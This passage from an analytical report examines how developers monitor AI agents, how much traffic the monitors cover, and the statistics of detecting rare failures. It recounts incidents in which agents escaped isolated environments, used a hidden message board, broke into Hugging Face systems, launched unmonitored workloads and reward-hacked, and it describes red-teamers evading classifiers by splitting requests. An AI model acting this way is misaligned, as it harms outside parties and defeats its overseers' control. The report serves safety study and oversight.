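| Internal Codex use | Skipped | All of it, at the same points | Never, because paging is off |
| Other monitored internal workloads | Screen the traffic first | Flagged cases and a random 5% of the rest | During working hours |

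OpenAI limits when alerts can page people because false alarms would otherwise wake them at night. Alerts from internal evaluations page someone only during working hours. If those hours take up 40 of the week's 168, such an alert can page someone during only about 24% of the week, even if the monitor runs continuously.

When paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. OpenAI plans a maximum of 30 minutes between reviews. It is also working on a safeguard that, according to Diario TI, would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. With both in place, an agent that misbehaved just after one review could work for up to 30 minutes before the next review and another 30 before the automatic pause, or about an hour in total, plus the time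 the reviewer and investigators need.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks in July and August. They found that its reviewer ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so a long stretch of uninterrupted work received no review until it ended. A limit on the gap between reviews would address this weakness. They also found that the system may have failed to review about 10% of Codex traffic between May and July, even though Codex was a monitored workload throughout.

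OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the testers found and is still working on one. METR and Redwood describe the exercise as a pilot. They did not assess the later changes, and OpenAI could remove information it considered confidential from what they published.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July incident began in a workload that had no misalignment monitoring. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in production, because these would have lowered the scores below the models' full abilities.

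That is a good reason to switch off a safeguard that blocks a model's actions, but not one that only observes them. A probe or a reviewer that reads the traffic and alerts staff does not change what the model can do, so operators can run an evaluation without blocking and still monitor it, provided they decide on blocking and monitoring separately.

Other kinds of monitoring were running, and some produced warnings weeks before the break-in.

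| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A network-security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of an internal software server, which OpenAI took offline |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed |
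| July 8 | Agents reached the internet by a new route |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 19 | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and began containment |

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, eleven days after the agents gained access to the internet. Earlier alerts had revealed network scanning and a compromised server, and responders had connected the June scanning to the message board. But the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped that the board existed or what it meant. Monitoring the agents' reasoning could have shown more directly what they were trying to do.

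OpenAI estimated in the incident report, which Henry quotes, that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company later tested its expanded system by replaying the recorded behaviour. The replay produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face.

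Neither Diario TI nor NDTV Profit says which layer raised that alert. There is some reason to doubt that it came from the probes. Henry notes that METR could not run the research model behind most of the activity, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model, nobody can recompute its activations from a transcript. If the model was still unavailable when OpenAI ran the replay, OpenAI could have tested the layers that read text, but it could have tested probes only by using saved activations from the original activity or another model.

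The same problem affects any operator who stores text in place of activations to save space. The text is an adequate substitute only while the operator keeps the exact version of the model and can run it. A company that retires a research model soon after an incident may lose the chance to examine what happened inside it.

The replay was also an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this case. OpenAI ran the replay itself, and no independent check has been published. Even a timely alert helps only if staff act on it. In June, staff received a warning and let the evaluation continue.

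The timing of the alert also matters because, under the paging rules OpenAI described in October, evaluations can page someone only during working hours. The break-in lasted from a Saturday to a Monday, so an alert that came only when it began might not have reached anyone until Monday. An alert soon after the escape would have come midweek.

### The training run in September

A case from September gives better evidence, because the monitors were running when it happened. During a training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that the team could investigate during the run. OpenAI then paused frontier reinforcement learning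 until it had strengthened its containment.

Here too, the press accounts credit the monitoring system as a whole. If this was a frontier reinforcement learning run and the October arrangement was already in place, the probes were not applied to the traffic, so a text-based layer must have flagged it. The September case would then be evidence for OpenAI's monitoring but not for its use of activations.

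Monitoring that runs alongside a model can also detect an action too late to stop it. Human review came 18 minutes after the escape, which was soon enough to investigate and prevent a long intrusion, but too late to prevent the first connection. Preventing that connection would have required better containment or a check that had to finish before the action could go ahead.

### Workloads started by agents

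At OpenAI, agents as well as staff start workloads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which agents launched new deployments without monitoring. OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, an evidence-based argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload. It intends to automatically terminate any workload that does not meet this requirement.

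Operators usually add monitors to one workload at a time, which leaves any workload they overlook unprotected. Under the new rule, an overlooked workload would stop running. The rule depends on a system that can find every workload, including unregistered ones.

Internal monitoring could make the rule easier to enforce. Every workload gets its model output from a serving engine, so an operator that builds probes into the engine monitors every workload the engine serves, regardless of who started it. Gaps would remain wherever someone runs a separate copy of the model on an engine without probes.

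OpenAI also wants to find out why the agents acted as they did. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, or they may have tended to evade it. The company plans to examine the models' activations, among other tests, so internal readings would be part of the investigation even where they weren't used for detection.

### OpenAI's outside customers

OpenAI runs an adapted version of the system for some outside customers. It covers tool use by models that exceed the critical cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. According to Diario TI, it monitors requests with tools when a customer's software connects to these models through the Responses interface, but not when it connects through the Chat Completions interface.

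Where the software supports it, the system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI's staff do not routinely receive flagged cases. This arrangement suits failures by the agent, which the customer usually wants to stop. It offers less protection if the person who receives the warning asked for the harmful action, so it can't replace the separate safeguards against misuse.

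OpenAI also honours its zero-retention agreements, which can limit how much of an agent's history is available to the monitor. This affects a text reviewer more than a probe, because a probe only has to store a running score.

### Access to activations by role

To read activations as they arise, an operator needs both the model's weights and control over the engine that runs the model. The table shows who has both.

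| Role | Can read activations? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Yes, on the servers it controls | Chooses for itself which workloads to cover |
| Customer of a closed model | No | Receives text and any alerts the developer provides |
| Host of an open-weight model | Yes, for the traffic it serves | Sees nothing of the traffic on other hosts |
| Person running their own copy | Yes | Can leave monitoring off |
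| Outside auditor | Only if the developer allows it | Depends on the terms of access |

Customers of a closed model don't have its weights, so they can't recompute the activations from their own transcripts, but they can build monitors that read text. Snowflake, a data-platform company, describes one such monitor in *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*. It has deployed the monitor internally and plans to offer it to customers. The monitor works in two stages and examines whole sequences of actions, because individual steps in a harmful sequence can look harmless. It can also take in safety signals from OpenAI, so a customer can benefit from a developer's monitoring without direct access to the model.

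A customer also has information that the developer lacks. In one of Snowflake's examples, an agent answering a support request includes restricted financial data in a reply to someone who isn't authorized to see it. Unless the agent's context includes the recipient's permissions, no one can detect the violation from the agent's activations, but the customer can detect it by checking its own access records.

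### Hosts of open-weight models

Companies that serve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have access to the models' internals, which customers of closed models lack. Fireworks AI applied the Jacobian Lens, a method from Anthropic's researchers, to two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. The method reads the hidden state at a chosen layer and estimates which words the model is likely to write. The experiment shows that a host can read the internals of a large current model. A service that checks all customer traffic for failures would need more, including labelled examples, thresholds and a way to respond to alerts.

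The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor the internals of copies running on other people's machines. It doesn't receive their traffic, and it may not know how many copies exist. Nobody can therefore say what share of a widely used open model's workload is monitored, even if several hosts monitor everything they serve.

Hosts running the same weights could share probes, because they get nearly the same activations for the same text. Each host would still have to check the threshold on its own traffic and retest the probe on any fine-tuned version, since Duan's experiments showed large losses after fine-tuning.

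People who run their own copy of a model have the fullest access to its internals, and a company that runs one can monitor its own agents. But someone who runs a model privately to plan an attack has no reason to install a probe and can remove any that came with the software. On private copies, probes can therefore protect cooperative users from the model's failures, but they can't prevent deliberate misuse.

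### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

A host or company without interpretability researchers may need someone else to build its probes. Goodfire, which collected the activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, has built probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer did not intend. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that the probes detect it in real time.

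Reward hacking is a useful target for operators to monitor because it was also behind the July break-in, in which the agents were trying to do well on an evaluation. A probe's score can't fully support the title's claim that models "know". A signal that accompanies cheating could represent an intention to cheat, or only features of situations where cheating is easy. The difference matters little for an alarm as long as the signal stays reliable in new situations, but it matters more to an investigator trying to establish why a model acted as it did.

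On November 5, Goodfire presented a way to use such signals in training as well. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and access to a file of answers, but told them not to open it. Ordinary training, which rewarded correct answers, taught the models to open the file almost every time. Goodfire's method instead rewards a model for how it reaches the answer, as measured by a probe, and the company says this sharply reduces cheating. It has tested the method only on models about 1/300 the size of the most advanced ones.

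Goodfire's approach is close to the opposite of OpenAI's practice, which keeps the results of its misalignment monitors out of the reward. It could prevent some cheating that a monitor would otherwise have to catch. But like any training against a probe, it needs an independent check on the behaviour, such as a record of whether the model opened the file.

### What outsiders can check

Most people have to rely on what developers publish about their monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders can't judge from the available information how effective Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring is overall. Offline monitors review an agent's work afterwards instead of stopping it as it happens.

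Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial transcripts of attacks, but not how many flagged transcripts reach a human reviewer after later filters discard some. If a monitor flagged 90% of attacks and the filters kept 70% of those, reviewers would see only 63% of the attacks. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this proves little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

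Diario TI reports that, in OpenAI's October account, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two other versions, Terra and Luna, although OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The account gives no detection rates, so it is unclear how many failures the Sol monitors missed.

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both companies' plans to bring in "embedded evaluators" who work inside the developer. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and examine how the company deploys its models. That access could include activations, but this isn't guaranteed, since employees' own access may vary.

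Funding and other business ties also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

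To check internal monitoring, an auditor would need a list of all workloads and the monitors on each, the monitors' thresholds, logs of skipped traffic, and a way to send test cases through the real system. Permission to read a few activations would not be enough. Without the list, an auditor could confirm that a probe works well but never learn that a workload runs without it.

### Legal duties

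European and US rules on monitoring after release generally leave the choice of method to the developer. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. It also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Neither duty mentions activations, and a provider could try to meet both with text logs, tests and user reports.

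The Act also allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, through a programming interface or other technical means, including its source code. Those other means might include reading activations, but this power to inspect a model does not require the provider to read its internal states continuously.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) comes closer to addressing the failures in this section. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. The law doesn't require any particular kind of monitor, so a company may have to report that a model evaded its monitoring but has no duty to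 read the model's activations to detect the evasion.

Tom's Guide reports that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed an accord at the White House that commits their companies to using independent external auditors. This oversight is voluntary, and the companies retain considerable control over what outsiders can examine, which risks they investigate and what they make public.

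## What a given coverage allows one to conclude about failures

A month without alarms can mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitors missed a failure. To judge which is more likely, an operator has to estimate how likely a failure would have been to trigger an alarm. That probability is very different for a fault that recurs every day and an event that happens once.

### The chance of catching one failure

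An internal monitor can stop a failure only if five conditions hold. The failure occurs in a monitored workload, the monitor reads that exchange, the activations it reads contain a trace of the failure, the reader fires on that trace, and a person or program acts on the alert in time. The chance that all five hold is a product:

P = w · e · t · r · a

Each letter is the probability that the corresponding condition, in the order listed, holds given that the earlier ones do. The first, w, is the share of failures that occur in monitored workloads, which can differ from the share of workloads that have monitors. If an operator monitors 90% of its workloads but half of all failures occur in the other 10%, w is 0.5.

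Suppose w is 0.9, the monitor reads every exchange (e = 1), t is 0.8, r is 0.7 and a is 0.5.

| Improvement | Chance of stopping the failure |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The reader recognises every trace (r = 1) | 36% |
| Staff act in time on 90% of alerts (a = 0.9) | 45% |
| Both | 65% |

The product can't exceed its smallest factor. If staff act in time on only half the alerts, even a perfect probe on all traffic would stop at most half of the failures. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, as it was for the unmonitored evaluations where the July break-in began.

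The first four factors also determine how much a month without alarms should reassure the operator. In the example, their product is 0.504, so a failure would have raised an alarm about half the time. If the operator had put the chance of a severe failure that month at 10%, seeing no alarm should lower that estimate to about 5%. If a failure had a 95% chance of raising an alarm, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

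Operators rarely know these factors for live traffic. A laboratory test on labelled failures measures t and r together, because it counts a failure with no trace as an ordinary miss. From here on, "recall" means this combined figure. Few published tests were run in live production. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present an approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report tests in live production.

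### Failures that recur

If the monitor reads a share s of exchanges and has recall r, it catches any one failure with probability sr and misses it with probability 1 − sr. If the same failure occurs k times and the misses are independent, the monitor misses all of them with probability (1 − sr)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − sr)^k

| Share read | Recall | Catches a single failure | Catches at least one of 20 | Failures needed for a 95% chance |
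|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 18% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 10% | 598 |
| 10% | 90% | 9% | 85% | 32 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | Over 99.9% | 2 |

For small samples, the last column is close to 3/(sr), so halving either the share read or the recall doubles the number of failures needed.

A large service reaches 299 failures quickly if the fault is at all common. Suppose an update causes a model to invent a refund policy in one exchange out of 10,000. The hypothetical service with 2 billion exchanges a day would produce 200,000 of these failures daily. A monitor that read a 1% sample and missed nothing in it would find about 2,000 on the first day, and the operator could then correct the fault before most of the harm occurred.

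Rarer faults take longer to catch. If a fault occurs ten times a day, a monitor that checks 1% of traffic with 90% recall takes 11 days on average to catch the first case, by which time about 110 have occurred. A severe failure that happens only once has a 99% chance of falling outside the 1% sample, so a monitor must check nearly all traffic to catch it reliably.

The calculation also assumes that the operator picks exchanges one by one at random. Suppose the operator instead picks 1% of customers at random and reads all their exchanges. If all 299 failures come from one customer's agent, the chance of finding any is 1%, because the sample contains either all of them or none.

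### Failures that a monitor always misses

Repetition makes a failure more likely to be detected only if the monitor has a new chance of catching it each time. A probe that cannot detect a kind of failure will miss the hundredth case for the same reason it missed the first.

Suppose one monitor is a probe that reads all traffic and always recognises 30% of the kinds of failure, but never the other 70%. Another monitor reads a random 10% of traffic and has 90% recall on every kind. The table gives each monitor's chance of catching at least one case of a randomly chosen kind of failure.

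| Times the failure occurs | Probe on all traffic | Reader of a 10% sample | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 9% | 36% |
| 4 | 30% | 31% | 52% |
| 20 | 30% | 85% | 89% |
| 100 | 30% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The probe is better for a single event, but the sample is better once a failure has occurred four times. Putting the probe's average recall of 30% into the formula would give 99.9% for 20 occurrences, far above the true 30%. An operator therefore can't use an average recall over many kinds of failure to calculate how likely the monitor is to find a recurring one. That calculation requires the recall for each kind, which is unavailable for kinds nobody has thought of. No existing reader has 90% recall on every kind, but one that reads text in context can come closer than a probe trained on a short list.

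The same problem affects combinations of monitors. OpenAI relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can still prevent or limit harm. If two monitors each catch 80% of failures and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. If they miss the same failures, together they still catch only 80%.

Monitors often miss the same cases because they were trained on the same data or labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes. They found that labels from their synthetic-data pipeline worked about as well, and the probe's errors still differed usefully from those of other classifiers.

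Attackers deliberately look for cases that several monitors all miss. Anthropic's first system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Red-teamers evaded both by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces across the functions of a computer program, then telling the model to reassemble it and reply in a disguised form. Two attacks of this type also made the model perform worse, reducing Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the difference between the two losses suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

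An additional monitor is most useful if it relies on a different kind of evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to find unfamiliar failures from users' responses. A user's annoyed correction can reveal a failure that no probe was trained to detect. This works only if the user notices the failure, so it is unlikely to reveal flattery or a convincing false report.

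### What zero findings rule out

Suppose a reviewer reads n random exchanges and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an operator checks n exchanges and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The limit is 0.3% after 1,000 exchanges without a failure, and 0.0003% after a million.

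The rule is common in medicine, where researchers face the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use it, as regulators require, when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials. The paper also warns that classifying side effects by this limit can make an unobserved one look more common than it is. The limit is the highest rate consistent with the data, so it shouldn't serve as an estimate of the actual rate.

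Anyone who reports zero events should also answer two questions from *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*: how thorough was the search, and how many people did the researchers study, and for how long? For a monitor, thoroughness is recall. With recall r, the limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(nr), so a reviewer who recognises half of the failures needs twice as many exchanges to support the same claim. If recall is zero for some kind of failure, finding none sets no limit on its rate, however many exchanges the monitor covers.

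### Estimating misses from a random audit

The rule puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but an operator may also want to estimate how many failures the probe has missed. OpenAI can make this estimate because, according to NDTV Profit, it reviews a random 5% of the activity its probes let through.

If the reviewer is perfect and finds six failures in the 5%, the best estimate for all the unflagged traffic is 6/0.05 = 120. The 95% range is wide, about 45 to 260, because six is a small count. If the reviewer finds none, there could still be as many as 58 failures, since the chance that the 5% would include none of them is 0.95^58, or just over 5%.

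These figures also give an estimate of the probe's recall. Suppose the probe flagged 90 failures in the same period and reviewers confirmed all of them.

| Misses found in the 5% audit | Estimated misses in all unflagged traffic | Estimated recall of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 (about 45 to 260) | 43% (about 26% to 67%) |
| 0 | 58 at most | At least 61% |

Even after a clean audit, the probe may therefore be missing almost four failures in ten. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of failures, the estimate from the six findings rises from 120 misses to 150, and the upper limit after a clean audit rises from 58 to 73. A reviewer that misses the same failures as the probe is a more serious problem, because the audit then finds few misses and the probe looks better than it is. Occasional checks by people or by a different company's model would help reveal this.

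The limit of 58 failures is the same for a company with 100,000 exchanges and one with 2 billion. For the smaller company it means a rate of about 0.06%, and for the larger one about three in 100 million. As traffic grows, an audit of a fixed share puts a tighter limit on the failure rate, but it gets no better at ruling out a small number of catastrophic failures. To be 95% confident that no failure was missed, the reviewer would have to read at least 95% of the unflagged traffic. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. A report of no burglaries from 99% of a city's residents is much stronger evidence that there were none than the same report from 10%.

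An operator can learn more from the same amount of review by sampling suspicious cases more heavily. For example, it could review half of the highest-scoring 1% of the unflagged traffic and 4.5% of the rest, again about 5% in total. It would then weight each failure it finds by one divided by that case's chance of being selected. Five failures found in the high-scoring group would stand for ten, and one found in the rest would stand for about 22, for an estimated total of about 32. The operator should still sample the low-scoring traffic, because failures of a kind the probe has not learned to detect may well have low scores.

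### False alarms when failures are rare

Better recall is of little use if false alarms far outnumber real ones. Suppose a failure occurs once per million exchanges, and a detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is also the share of live traffic that Anthropic's cascade would have refused. In a million exchanges, the detector raises an average of 0.9 real alarms and 500 false ones, so only about one alarm in 557 is real.

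At 2 billion exchanges a day, that would mean a million flags, of which 1,800 are real. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight hours a day.

In a cascade, later stages remove most of the false alarms before anyone looks at them. Suppose a second model reads only the flagged exchanges, recognises 90% of the failures among them and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones. An investigating agent then examines the exchanges that remain, recognises 90% of the failures and wrongly passes on 5% of the harmless ones.

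| Stage | Real failures left per million exchanges | False alarms left | Share of cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1 | 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| After the detector | 0.90 | 500 | 0.2% |
| After the second model | 0.81 | 5 | 14% |
| After the investigating agent | 0.73 | 0.25 | 74% |

After the last stage, three in four of the remaining cases are real, and the second model had to read only about 500 of every million exchanges. But recall falls at every stage, from 90% after the first to 73% after the last.

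The calculation depends on the second model's error rate on the cases the detector selects. That rate can be much higher than on ordinary traffic, because the detector and the second model may both react to the same harmless exchanges, such as legitimate questions from chemists. If the second model wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless cases it received, 150 false alarms would remain per million exchanges, and only about 0.5% of the flagged cases would be real. Developers should therefore test a later stage on the cases the earlier stage sends it.

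Confirming a very low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. For half of all flags to be real in this example, the rate would have to be 0.9 per million. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 3.3 million harmless exchanges with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

### Detection delay and the time to harm

An alert prevents harm only if the response comes before the harm is complete. Suppose a monitor checks an agent at fixed intervals of I minutes, and staff or software need R minutes to respond. If a failure starts at a random moment and takes H minutes to do its harm, the chance of stopping it in time is:

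(H − R) / I

Results below zero count as zero and results above one count as one. The table uses a response time of five minutes for the two periodic checks and assumes that every check detects the failure. In the second column, software holds back each action until the score is ready.

| Time from start to harm | Token scores that can block the action | Check every 30 minutes | Check once a day |
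|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 minutes | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 hour | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 30 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best interval between checks therefore depends on the failure. In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alert came more than 30 hours before the break-in, so even a response several hours after the alert could have prevented it. In the September escape, the model had already reached the internet when a person began reviewing the alert. Checking every 10 minutes instead of every 30 would have made little difference in July and might still have been too slow in September.

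Frequent checks are most valuable for actions that cause harm within minutes. Holding every action until it is checked would slow the agent down, so an operator might hold only irreversible actions, such as deletions, and review the rest at longer intervals.

If a fault recurs, even a late alarm lets the operator prevent all later cases, so the relevant delay is the time until the first detection. For the fault that occurs ten times a day, the average wait of 11 days in a 1% sample matters far more than whether each review takes five minutes or five hours.

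### Forecasting behaviour too rare to sample

Counting failures provides little evidence about behaviour that has not yet occurred. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore estimates each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model would show a given behaviour if it answered that prompt again. If the model refuses a prompt 999 times out of 1,000, a single test will probably miss the failure, but the prompt's elicitation probability is about 0.1%.

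The method uses the riskiest prompts to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it often follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−β)

The forecasting method fits the constants C and β to the ten riskiest test prompts and extends the curve. If one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, the size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

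| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 such prompts once each would probably find no failure, but could predict that a million prompts would include some that cause a failure about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, it was that close in 72% of cases. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. These figures mostly concern the probability that the model produces one particular sentence, which is much easier to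 compute than the probability that it gives any useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time, and was right in 75% of cases.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be enough to decide whether a release needs more safeguards. A bigger weakness is that the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, while in practice attackers change their methods and users find new uses for a model. Jones and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, applying the method during deployment, where an operator could track the highest elicitation probability so far and forecast how much longer the risk would stay low.

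Estimating small probabilities by asking the same question thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's residual stream that makes harmful answers more likely, sample answers from this altered model, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer x counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

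Estimate = average of [ P_original(x) / P_altered(x) ] over all samples, counting harmless answers as zero

For example, if the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 attempts, 500 samples from it would probably contain no harmful answer. If the altered model does so half the time, 500 samples contain about 250 harmful answers, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimated rate for the original model is 250 × (1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. On their benchmarks, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary repetition.

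Their results also show that testing a single answer per question can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once, using its most likely words. When it answered each question 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording had an even larger effect: for one question about spreading xenophobia, the same model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in 8 million to 28% with the most harmful of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A developer therefore needs to test many versions of a question. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm, and the experiments covered only single answers from small models without written reasoning.

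A third method works without access to the weights. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. They test random prompts, keep the fraction that produces the most extreme answers, generate variations whose answers are at least as extreme, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three steps and half of the last set reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.5, or 0.05%. They estimated the probability of excessively long answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they caution that these probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

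OpenAI's approach is closer to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and replace the last answer with one from the new model. The share of new answers that show a given failure is the forecast of its rate in deployment. Across 60 combinations of failure and model release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, but the simulation was better for most of the rates that changed substantially.

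Williams and colleagues also calculated how common a new kind of failure would have to be for their search to rule it out. They examined about 700,000 answers from GPT-5.4's real deployment and assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind meets this condition if it would appear at least 20 times on average, which is a rate of about 0.003% (20/700,000). The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but it applies to a single kind of failure that the audit would recognise from one case.

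The audit found no new kind of failure, but a failure just below its detection limit could still occur about 57,000 times a day at a service with 2 billion daily exchanges. The result also applies only to the sampled traffic, which excluded business customers, API use, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily to find still rarer failures, then correcting for the bias. An operator can do the same in an audit. Without such a method, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. At 2 billion conversations a day, the same failure would occur about 200 times a day.
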